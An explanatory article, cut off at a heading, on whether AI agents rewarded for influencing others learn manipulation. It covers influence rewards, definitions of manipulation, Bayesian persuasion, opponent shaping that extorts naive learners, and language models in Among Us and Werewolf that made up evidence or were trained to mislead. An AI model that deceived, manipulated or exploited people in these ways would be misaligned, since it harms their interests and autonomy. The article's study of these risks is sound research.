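# The risk that AI agents trained to influence others become tools of manipulation

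## What does it mean to train an agent to influence others?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some measurable result. Often those surroundings include people or other agents, and the result depends on what they do. For example, a game-playing program does better when its opponent makes a certain move, and a shopping site earns more when a visitor buys. Developers can train an agent to influence others directly, by rewarding it when somebody else's behaviour changes. The agent that learns to bring about the change is the influencer, and the agent or person whose behaviour it changes is the target.

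The concern is that training an agent to influence others makes it skilled at manipulation. An advertiser or a government could then use that skill, or the agent could develop it without anyone intending it to. How serious the concern is depends a good deal on what the training rewards. It also depends on where influence becomes manipulation, since people influence one another all the time, mostly without doing anything wrong.

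### Learning from reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, and picks an action. The action leads to a new state and a number, called the reward, both of which come from the agent's surroundings. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose internal numbers determine how likely each action is in each state. Training runs the policy many times, adds up the rewards and adjusts the network's numbers so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely.

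*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard statement of the goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count.

That sum doesn't include the designer's intentions, so if a trick yields slightly more reward than the intended behaviour, training moves the policy towards the trick. Suppose the reward is minutes of video watched. Good recommendations raise it, but so does steering the viewer into a very long series, because people who have spent hours on something tend to carry on whether or not they enjoy it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They add that the horizon matters too, because no system can get a viewer addicted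 in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps has the opportunity.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple game that shows why influence over others is worth having. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The points are as follows:

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
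| **Player A defects** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Learning agents end up with the same result. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had two copies of a small language model play the game in runs of twenty rounds, each learning from its own reward. Both were naive learners, which means each treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. They settled into mutual defection, at an average of 1 point a round.

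Suppose one player can change what the other does. Moving the target from defection to cooperation raises the influencer's score from 1 point to 3 if the influencer also cooperates, and from 1 to 4 if it keeps defecting. An agent that maximises only its own points therefore gains from influence, and in a single round it gains most by exploiting the target, which leaves the target with 0. Over repeated rounds, the target may learn to retaliate. If the reward is instead the sum of both players' points, mutual cooperation is worth 6 and exploitation only 4. This reward is an example of a pro-social objective, a training goal that counts the welfare of others, including the target.

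### What the reward pays for

"Rewarded for influence" can describe three quite different arrangements.

The loosest kind of reward, an influence reward, grows with the change an agent causes in another's behaviour, whatever that change is. Jaques and colleagues built one in 2019. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes it as rewarding each agent for its causal effect on what other agents do, whether or not the effect benefits anybody.

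Businesses and campaigns usually want a particular outcome, such as a purchase or a vote. A car salesman on commission, for example, earns nothing for a lively conversation if the customer doesn't buy a car.

An agent can also be rewarded for an outcome that influence only helps to bring about. No one tells a waiter who lives on tips to flatter customers, but flattery brings larger tips. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine an AI counterpart. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet she would have rejected at the start. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them.

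Cases like Alice's are the hardest to spot because her assistant is rewarded for something that sounds like good service, whereas anyone who reads the salesman's contract can see what he is after.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's ability to deliberate, and coercion removes acceptable options until only one remains. Manipulation fits neither description, and philosophers still disagree about how to define it.

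*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, describes an agent that nudges its user to stand up. If the agent does this because the user's vital signs suggest a health risk, it may well serve the user's interests. It may be exploiting the user if it sends the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer's rule about healthy behaviour. We can test the definitions by comparing a fitness coach and an insurer's agent that send the same message to the same user.

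Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort the existing definitions of manipulation along four axes, starting with *incentives*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. One way to check for an incentive is to draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the agent's actions to its reward that runs through the person. The coach and the insurer's agent both have such a path, since both gain when the wearer stands. But the coach's reward depends on the wearer's health, while the insurer's agent needs only a record of compliance. If the wearer had a sprained ankle, standing would still raise the insurer's agent's reward but could lower the coach's. An agent that has an incentive may also never act on it if it has too little data or training.

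In their usage, a system *intends* a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective. This involves no claim about machine minds. One proposed test is to alter the effects of the agent's actions and see whether its policy adapts. An agent that switches to a sterner message when the friendly one stops working looks like it is planning, but a good coach would do the same. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but if a definition of manipulation leaves it out, a single unlucky message from a system still trying things at random could count as manipulation.

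*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and here the two senders do differ. The wearer takes the insurer's message for medical advice. If the message had included the words "your insurer counts this", and she had been happy to go along, Carroll, Chan and colleagues would call it persuasion. They admit that they cannot say in general how much a person must know. Knowing that an algorithm is at work might be enough, or the person might need to know how its makers trained it.

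Richens and colleagues define an action as harmful to someone if she would have been better off without it. By this definition, an insurer's wearable device that nudges people to stand up may do no harm, since standing up is good for most people, but many wearers would still resent it. The definition also requires a baseline for comparison. People's habits and opinions shift anyway, and deciding which shifts would have been natural is a value judgement.

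The philosophical accounts classify the case differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of them into three families.

On one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that *bypasses reason*. A buzz on the wrist that gets someone to her feet before she has thought about it bypasses her reason no matter who sent it, so either both the coach and the insurer's agent manipulate her or neither does. It is also unclear what counts as bypassing. If it means escaping deliberation altogether, nagging and guilt trips don't count as manipulation, since their targets notice them. If it means any non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation.

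On the *trickery* view, a manipulator leads the target into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or misplaced attention. The insurer's agent is manipulative on this view if it lets the wearer think her heart is in danger, but the coach isn't as long as its alarm matches the risk. On *pressure* accounts, a manipulator imposes burdens on the target that fall short of coercion, so an agent that buzzed every ten minutes or hinted at a higher premium would count as manipulative. Most defenders of these accounts claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

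Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden, whereas Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably must be. In one of his examples of manipulation, a father who conceals nothing repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation whenever the target saw through it, and the duty to prevent it would shift towards the victim.

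Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is *careless influence*. The manipulator uses some method to try to get the target to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons she has for doing so. The insurer's agent fits this definition if training selected its message only because it gets people out of their chairs. The coach also fits if its message was selected in the same way, even though its wearer has an excellent reason to stand. Klenk accepts such results. He says that parents steer small children without appealing to reasons, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible.

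That result matters for any plan to make agents that influence others safe by giving them kind objectives. An agent whose reward perfectly tracked the target's welfare could still manipulate the target, because a reward for good outcomes doesn't depend on how the target comes to choose them.

Another difficulty is that a trained system may not have intentions of the human kind. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and screen layouts and keeps whatever increases purchases. It could end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some would say this isn't manipulation, because there is no intent. Others would say that machines can manipulate in a looser sense, or would blame a designer for taking too little care. For practical purposes, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting the target's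 reasoning. This definition covers open guilt trips as well as hidden nudges, and an investigator can look for such influence in an agent's behaviour without first settling what the agent intends. The insurer's nudge counts as manipulation if the wearer gets up because of her mistaken trust.

### Three forms of the concern

The most direct worry is that owners will misuse agents that are skilled at influencing people. Jenkins and colleagues list people who use their agents against other people as a separate problem from agents that steer their own users. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* calls manipulation a useful tool for autocrats and a serious problem for democracies, because it appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy rests.

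An agent can learn the skills of manipulation from training that has a good purpose. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), which set out to promote cooperation between AI systems, made this point early. An agent that cooperates well understands others, sends messages they believe and makes commitments they can rely on. The same abilities can help it find a target's weak points, lie convincingly and make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues thought it might be hard to train the cooperative skills without the coercive ones.

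Manipulation could also *appear as a side effect*. A system trained on clicks, watch time or users' approval may learn manipulative tactics because they work. Carroll, Chan and colleagues made this argument in 2023, mostly by reasoning about incentives. Their evidence from real platforms was suggestive at best. Companies had found it necessary to demote angry posts and clickbait in their own recommendations, but angry posts may have spread because the systems had learned to exploit anger or because people like to share them.

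In the last form, *competition selects for influence*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes selection at two levels. Training reinforces some behaviours over others, and afterwards developers and customers keep some systems and drop the rest. Where success means beating rivals, an agent can benefit from deception or spite because its rivals' losses help it. The paper cites a simulation in which an agent whose interests partly conflicted with those of the other agents learned to manipulate them through a shared communication channel.

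Selection does not always favour worse behaviour, however. Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, who had populations of language models play a repeated social dilemma and let later generations inherit the successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90% among copies of Claude, began near 70% and fell among copies of GPT-4, and was often below 60% among copies of Gemini. The models' starting dispositions evidently mattered, though the experiment used only one game and models that are now old. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the Hammond study in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics the study describes had not yet emerged.

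### Influence that people need

Some useful agents have to influence people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what the pupil believes, so it would be useless without influence. People can also ask to be influenced, such as when someone wants a recommender to get them to study more.

Therapy is a clearer example of a task that needs influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie approves of at the outset and optimises only for that. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Coordination also needs influence. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma stay at 1 point each, but an agent that can move the other towards cooperation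 could raise both to 3.

Dafoe and colleagues go further and suggest that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off on the whole. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard stay roughly level. They add that larger cooperative structures have historically done better than small parasitic ones. They offer this as a hypothesis, and gains in coercive skill cancel out only if both sides improve. A shopper dealing with an advertiser's agent, or a citizen dealing with a government's, has had no matching training.

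They also ask whether some abilities favour cooperation over coercion. Contracts that bind several parties, reputation systems and trusted mediators might. Non-binding communication might too, because listeners can ignore it if it keeps leaving them worse off. That protection is weaker for the wearer of the fitness band, who has no obvious way to tell whether a message comes from her coach or her insurer.

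## What do agents learn when influence itself is rewarded?

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents in two simple video games for any change they caused in what other agents did. These agents cooperated more than agents without the influence reward, and as a group they collected more food.

How reassuring this result is depends on why it happened. Jaques and colleagues attribute it partly to an agent's ability to ignore messages that don't benefit it. If they are right, the same ability might protect other listeners, including people. But an example from economics exposes a gap in this argument, and later experiments pose further challenges to both the argument and the reward.

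### How the reward works

In this design, an influencer's reward at each step is

r = αe + βc

Here e is the ordinary reward from the game, such as a point for picking an apple, and c is the influence reward. The designers choose α and β, the weights on the two rewards.

The value of c comes from a counterfactual question, meaning a question about something that did not happen. How would the target's next action have changed if the influencer had acted differently in the same situation? To answer it, the training program starts with the probabilities of the target's next actions, given what the influencer actually did. It then substitutes other actions that the influencer might have taken and works out the target's probabilities for each. The average of these, weighted by how likely the influencer was to take each action, describes how the target would behave if it took no account of the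 influencer. The influence reward is the distance between the actual probabilities and this average:

c = D_KL[ p(target's action | influencer's action, situation) ‖ p(target's action | situation) ]

With several targets, the program adds up the distances. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over every possible action a, and it is zero when p and q match. It is measured in nats, the unit of information based on the natural logarithm.

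Suppose the target can go left or right, and the influencer is equally likely to wave or stand still. After a wave, the target goes right 90% of the time. Otherwise it goes right 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so a wave earns

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

Standing still earns the influencer the same reward as waving. The wave helps the target if there is an apple on the right and harms it if there is a pit, but the influencer gets 0.37 nats in both cases because the formula contains only the target's probabilities, not what the target gains or loses.

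Jaques and colleagues prove that c, averaged over the influencer's actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one agent's action helps you predict the other's. If the influencer waved 90% of the time, the target's average would rise to 82% right, and one more wave would hardly shift it. The influencer's average reward would drop from 0.37 to 0.15 nats. An influencer therefore gets the most reward by varying its behaviour in a way that others respond to, which helps to explain what the agents learn.

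### Apples and signals

Both games put five agents on a map, where each sees only its own surroundings and gets a point for every apple it picks. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so picking too many can leave a patch permanently bare. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but everyone loses if they all do that. Jaques and colleagues measured success by the group's total points.

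In the first experiment, influencers could affect others only through their ordinary movements. The training program read the targets' policies directly to compute the influence reward, c, and the influencers always chose their actions first. Agents in one comparison group could see what others were doing but received no reward for influence. They did better than standard learners, and the groups with influencers ended up doing better still.

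In one *Cleanup* run, a single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered about as they waited for apples to grow. When it moved, the others could infer that an apple had appeared, perhaps outside their view, and while it stood still, an agent at the river could tell that there was nothing to pick yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. The influencer probably signalled honestly because it also earned points for apples, so walking towards an empty patch would have wasted its time. The other agents had a reason to watch it because, in the best setting for *Cleanup*, the designers also rewarded them for responding to the influencer.

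The second experiment added a message channel. At each step every agent sent one symbol, from a set of nine in *Cleanup* and seven in *Harvest*, and the others received it at the next step. The symbols started with no meaning. Each agent had one policy for moving, which learned only from game points, and a separate policy for sending messages, which could also earn the influence reward. In *Cleanup*, messages worked best with α = 0, so the message policy learned from influence alone. In *Harvest*, the best setting was α = 1 and β = 4.825, which would make 0.37 nats of influence worth about 1.8 apples.

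Agents rewarded only with game points showed almost no sign of coordinating through their messages. When senders were also rewarded for influence, they matched their symbols to their actions more consistently, and listeners occasionally acted on those symbols. A sender's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps.

These methods need access to the target's policy, which nobody has for a person or a stranger's AI system. In the third experiment, each agent instead trained its own model to predict other agents' next moves from their past behavior, and used the predictions to estimate its influence. It earned the influence reward only for agents in view, because its predictions were better for them. Influence training can therefore work from just a record of how the target behaves.

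The table below shows the final group scores. The last row shows those for an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues, which penalises unequal scores and requires agents to see one another's rewards.

| | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learners | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through movements | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |
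| Penalty for unequal scores | 275 | 750 |

Influence agents beat the standard learners every time, but no version was best in both games. The figures come from the best settings found in a search, each run five times. Jaques and colleagues also left out *Harvest* runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the total.

A small side experiment suggests why agents rewarded for influence turned out to be helpful. One agent was locked in a box, while another could either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. A standard learner never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward jumped at that moment. Freeing another agent changes what that agent does, which earns the influence reward. But the same formula would reward an agent for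 locking another one in, if that changed the other's next action as sharply. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways, and add that cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between α and β.

### Listeners who are free to ignore

They argue that messages do not have this weakness, because nothing forces a listener to act on a symbol. The listener's policy for moving is trained only on the listener's own game points, so a message will change how the listener moves only if responding brings in more points. They conclude that an influential message must contain information that is useful to the listener.

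They offer some evidence. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, agents that responded more to messages also earned more. The correlation was 0.67 in *Cleanup* and a modest 0.34 in *Harvest*, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In *Harvest*, differences in responsiveness account for only about 12% of the differences in earnings. The link may also not be causal. Some settings make learning go better in general, and agents that learn well might both respond more to messages and pick more apples.

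The argument also depends on the same agents meeting repeatedly, as they do in these games. A sender that lies then loses its influence as listeners learn to disregard it. Jaques and colleagues say this may not hold when the two sides meet only once. For example, a scammer who phones a thousand strangers loses very little when one of them learns not to trust him.

Even with plenty of time, the argument shows only that listening is no worse for the target than ignoring, not that she learns what she would most like to know.

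### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how wide that gap can be. A judge wants to reach the correct verdict, while a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge acquits everybody, since each defendant is probably innocent, and she is right 70% of the time. A complete investigation would lead her to convict exactly the 30 guilty people.

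The prosecutor can get more convictions from a less thorough investigation. He chooses one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant, but also for three in seven of the innocent ones:

| | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence points to guilt** | 30 | 30 |
| **Evidence points to innocence** | 0 | 40 |

The judge knows how the investigation works. When the evidence points to guilt, she calculates a 50% chance of guilt, which makes convicting as good as acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. He could make sure of it by implicating slightly fewer innocent people. She convicts 60 defendants and acquits 40. She is right about 30 of those she convicts and all 40 of those she acquits, or 70% of the total. The investigation has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60% without changing her accuracy.

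This judge reasons perfectly, hears no lies and is free to ignore the prosecutor. She has no reason to, because her verdicts would be no more accurate if she did. The arrangement harms the 30 innocent defendants she convicts, who have no part in the exchange between her and the prosecutor.

Unlike this prosecutor, an agent with only the influence reward gains nothing from convictions as such, but its reward still does not favour candour. If we take the judge's verdict as the target's action, the agent earns an average of 0.61 nats for a complete investigation and 0.67 for the prosecutor's version. It earns the maximum, 0.69, when the judge convicts exactly half of the defendants. The agent would earn this maximum by implicating all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones, in which case the judge would be right 80% of the time, or by implicating 25 of each, in which case she would be right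 only 70% of the time.

The example makes the strong assumption that the sender can commit himself. The prosecutor fixes the investigation in advance, the judge sees its design, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully whatever it is. If he were free to say "guilty", he would say it about everyone, and the judge would learn nothing and go back to acquitting everyone. The argument that the receiver is free to ignore the sender is strongest when the messages are cheap talk of this kind. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender without commitment can never gain more than one who has it, so their result is an upper limit on what a sender can gain.

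They also describe cases that come close to commitment. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers register a trial's design before they enrol anyone. A trained agent may have some commitment by default, because its policy stays fixed once training ends, and a listener who deals with it often can learn how far to trust its messages.

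Later theory has shown that a sender may not need full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) models a sender who gathers evidence in private and then picks which verifiable results to show. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run, so she can't be sure that she has seen every result. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as one with full commitment.

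Listeners that are still learning may be harder to influence. According to *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), signals sway a learning receiver only if following them is consistently in the receiver's interest. Under the prosecutor's scheme, the judge does equally well by convicting or acquitting an implicated defendant, so a learner with slightly wrong estimates could easily settle on ignoring the prosecutor. A cautious prosecutor might implicate 25 innocent people instead of 30. He would still get 55 convictions, and the judge would be right 75% of the time.

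### Later tests of the reward

Other researchers have had trouble getting the influence reward to teach useful communication. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) gave a speaker and a listener a picture of one digit each. The speaker could send one of 20 symbols, and both scored if the listener named the sum of the two digits. With the influence reward, useful communication emerged in none of 50 runs, the same as with no extra reward. When they instead encouraged the speaker to send different symbols for different digits, it emerged in 98% of runs. The influence reward also brought no significant gain in a treasure hunt where one agent could find the treasure and only the other could reach it.

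Their explanation for the failure in the digit task is that, for a listener with fixed habits, the most influential way of sending symbols has nothing to do with which digit the speaker sees. Similarly, a wave earns 0.37 nats whether or not there is an apple. Only the listener can link influence to meaning, by responding to symbols that mean something and ignoring the rest. In the digit task, the speaker never gained any influence over the listener.

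*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) reports the reverse problem, in which agents sent informative messages that nobody acted on, and recommends measuring the effect on the listener. A natural remedy is to train agents to pay attention to messages, but Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of acting on a message are actively unhelpful, and that an agent that listens becomes easier to exploit when interests conflict.

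*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) describes two agents that moved around a circle and each felt a buzz when they crossed. The first agent had a private signal and scored whenever the second was in the correct half of the circle, while the second scored nothing for being there. When both agents earned a reward for influencing and for responding to influence, the first learned to steer the second into the half it wanted. When both earned a reward only for influencing, steering became harder, and with neither reward the second agent did not cooperate. Fernando and colleagues present this as a way to get cooperation, as between a teacher and a pupil. It also shows how a designer can get around a listener's freedom to ignore influence by rewarding the listener separately for responding.

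Some researchers have changed what the reward measures. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) proposes that an agent raise or lower others' returns according to how they affected its own. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the designer can choose whose control over the future an agent should increase.

When agents are language models, their messages are sentences, so researchers can check whether the influential ones are true. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the game *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to identify an imposter who is secretly killing them. After someone reports a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect. A crewmate's message earned a reward equal to the rise in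 the crewmates' total confidence that the true imposter was guilty. This rewarded influence only when it moved crewmates towards the truth, so it looks much safer than the reward Jaques and colleagues used. The training also taught crewmates to work out from the discussion who the imposter was.

The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, though the reward for speaking contributed relatively little to this gain. The crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others, so their listeners could reach a correct belief from false evidence. This is manipulation in the sense that it exploits the listeners' reasoning, even though it served their interests. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

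They also trained imposters on the reverse of the speaking reward. The imposters learned to imitate how crewmates talked and to blame others, which sometimes fooled the crewmates. Even so, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56% as both sides adapted to each other, so learning to listen gave them some protection.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models to mislead other players. They used the game *One Night Werewolf*, in which the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the others fail to catch him. They rewarded a model playing the Minion for getting the others to vote for an innocent player of its choice. The rate at which the others voted for that player rose for all five trained models, by between 2.1% and 28.7%. For the model that improved most, the werewolf team's win rate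 rose by 48%.

A second task, in the game *Avalon*, came close to testing the counterfactual directly. The other players voted on a proposed team before seeing the trained model's message, and again afterwards. The model received a reward when the final vote matched the outcome it was supposed to push for, and a larger one if its message had moved votes in that direction. Its success rate rose by 10.6% to 21.3%, depending on the model. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for winning, across six games of this type, the models did not reliably get better at playing.

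The Minion's listeners could ignore it, and they lost games by following it. But they were pretrained models that did not keep learning as the Minion improved, so they could not learn that its advice was bad. Someone meeting a persuasive agent for the first time is in much the same position.

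## When does steering another learner end in cooperation, and when in exploitation?

A target that keeps learning can find out that an influencer's advice is bad and stop following it. But its learning also allows a new kind of influence, because the influencer's responses affect which habits the target picks up. Researchers call this shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate how another player learns, though much of the research aimed to get selfish agents to cooperate.

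The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how shaping can lead to either result. In that game, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. Suppose the influencer answers defection with defection in the next round, and answers cooperation with cooperation only some of the time, with probability q. Cooperating then costs the target 1 point now and brings it an average of 3q points in the next round. The target therefore has a reason to learn to cooperate whenever q is above one third. If it always cooperates, the average points per round are:

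| How often the influencer returns cooperation | Influencer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 3 |
| 60% of the time | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 34% of the time | 3.66 | 1.02 |

A target that always defected would get 1 point, so cooperating is its best choice in every row. An influencer that always returns cooperation is playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The lower two rows show extortion strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. As Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extortion fixes a straight-line relationship between the two players' scores that favours the extortioner. At 60%, for example, the influencer's gain over 1 point is three times the target's, however the target plays. The target could hold out for better terms by punishing the influencer, but only if it realises that the influencer might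 change its strategy too.

### Anticipating what the target will learn

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that builds shaping into an agent's learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that determine the influencer's and the target's policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the total rewards they can expect. A naive learner adjusts only its own numbers to raise its own reward:

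change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how much V₁ would rise for a small increase in each number in θ₁.

A LOLA agent assumes that the target is about to take a naive step of its own, η ∇₂V₂, and maximises the reward it will get after that step. For small steps, this leads to the rule

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Everything after the plus sign is new. ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in the target's policy would benefit the influencer. The cross term, ∇₁∇₂V₂, describes how a change in the influencer's policy would alter the target's next learning step. Their product favors changes in the influencer's policy that lead the target to learn what benefits the influencer. In the prisoner's dilemma, an influencer using this rule can learn to return cooperation, because doing so teaches the target to cooperate. The rule uses the target's reward, V₂,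 only to predict what the target will learn, and gives the influencer no incentive to raise that reward for its own sake.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player lost 1 point if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 3 and the defector lost nothing. Two naive learners lost an average of 1.99 each per round, while two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and lost only 1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent lost 1.28 and the naive learner lost 1.54. The naive learner did worse than its opponent, but better than it would have done against another naive learner.

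LOLA requires the parameters of the target's policy, or estimates of them from its behaviour, which work less well. It also accounts for only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues removed this second restriction with model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS). They treated the target's learning as one long game, in which each move is the influencer's policy for a full episode of the ordinary game. The target learns after each episode, and then the influencer chooses its next policy. The influencer is rewarded for its total over all the episodes, so it can learn by trial and error which policies work well in the long run, without knowing how the target learns.

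The longer view made the influencer much more exploitative. In the same game of losses, M-FOS lost 0.51 per round against a naive learner, which lost 2.14. The naive learner would have lost less by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection.

An extortion strategy alone could not have pushed a target that low, since a target that fully adjusts to it can always defect and lose no more than 2. M-FOS had time to exploit the naive learner's cooperative habits because the learner unlearned them in small steps. When Lu and colleagues tried a target that computed its best reply to each new policy, M-FOS settled on something close to extortion and lost 0.71 per round.

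### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same. In their prisoner's dilemma experiment from the first section, they replaced one of the two naive learners with an influencer trained with a version of M-FOS adapted to language models. Each training trial had five episodes of twenty rounds. The naive target saw only the last round's moves and updated its policy after every episode. The influencer also saw a running count of past outcomes, and updated its policy only after the whole trial, to maximise its total points.

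They used three other games as well:

- In *matching pennies*, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match, and loses a point if they don't.
- In *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other. They get 2 points each if both swerve and lose 5 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.
- In the *stag hunt*, two players get 4 points each for hunting a stag together and 1 each for both hunting hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3.

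These are the average points per round after training, from five runs with different random starting points, or ten for the naive pairs in chicken and the stag hunt:

| | Two naive learners | Influencer | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

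In the prisoner's dilemma, the influencer first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a steady level that kept the target cooperating, and finally let it decline slowly. The target ended up with 0.10 points per round, when it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long a target that kept learning would have continued to cooperate.

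Together, the two players earned 4.06 points per round, about twice the total for two naive learners. Jaques and colleagues measured success by the group's total points, and by that measure this exploitation would count as an improvement.

The influencer's extra information does not explain its advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a running count of the outcomes in the current episode, both players still ended up with 1 point per round. The researchers also trained the influencer against targets that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and it did about equally well against each.

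The outcome did depend on the influencer's payoffs. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, because hunting a stag alone earns nothing. The influencer does best when both players hunt the stag, so it steered the target towards doing so, and both gained. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the influencer got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. The target's payoffs stayed the same, but its score rose to 2.86, while the influencer scored 5.88. Rewarding the influencer with the sum of both players' points would instead have favoured the influencer cooperating while the target defected.

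The experiments used a single model with 2 billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. The players could answer only with fixed symbols such as C and D, so the influencer could not make promises, threaten or lie.

### When both sides can shape

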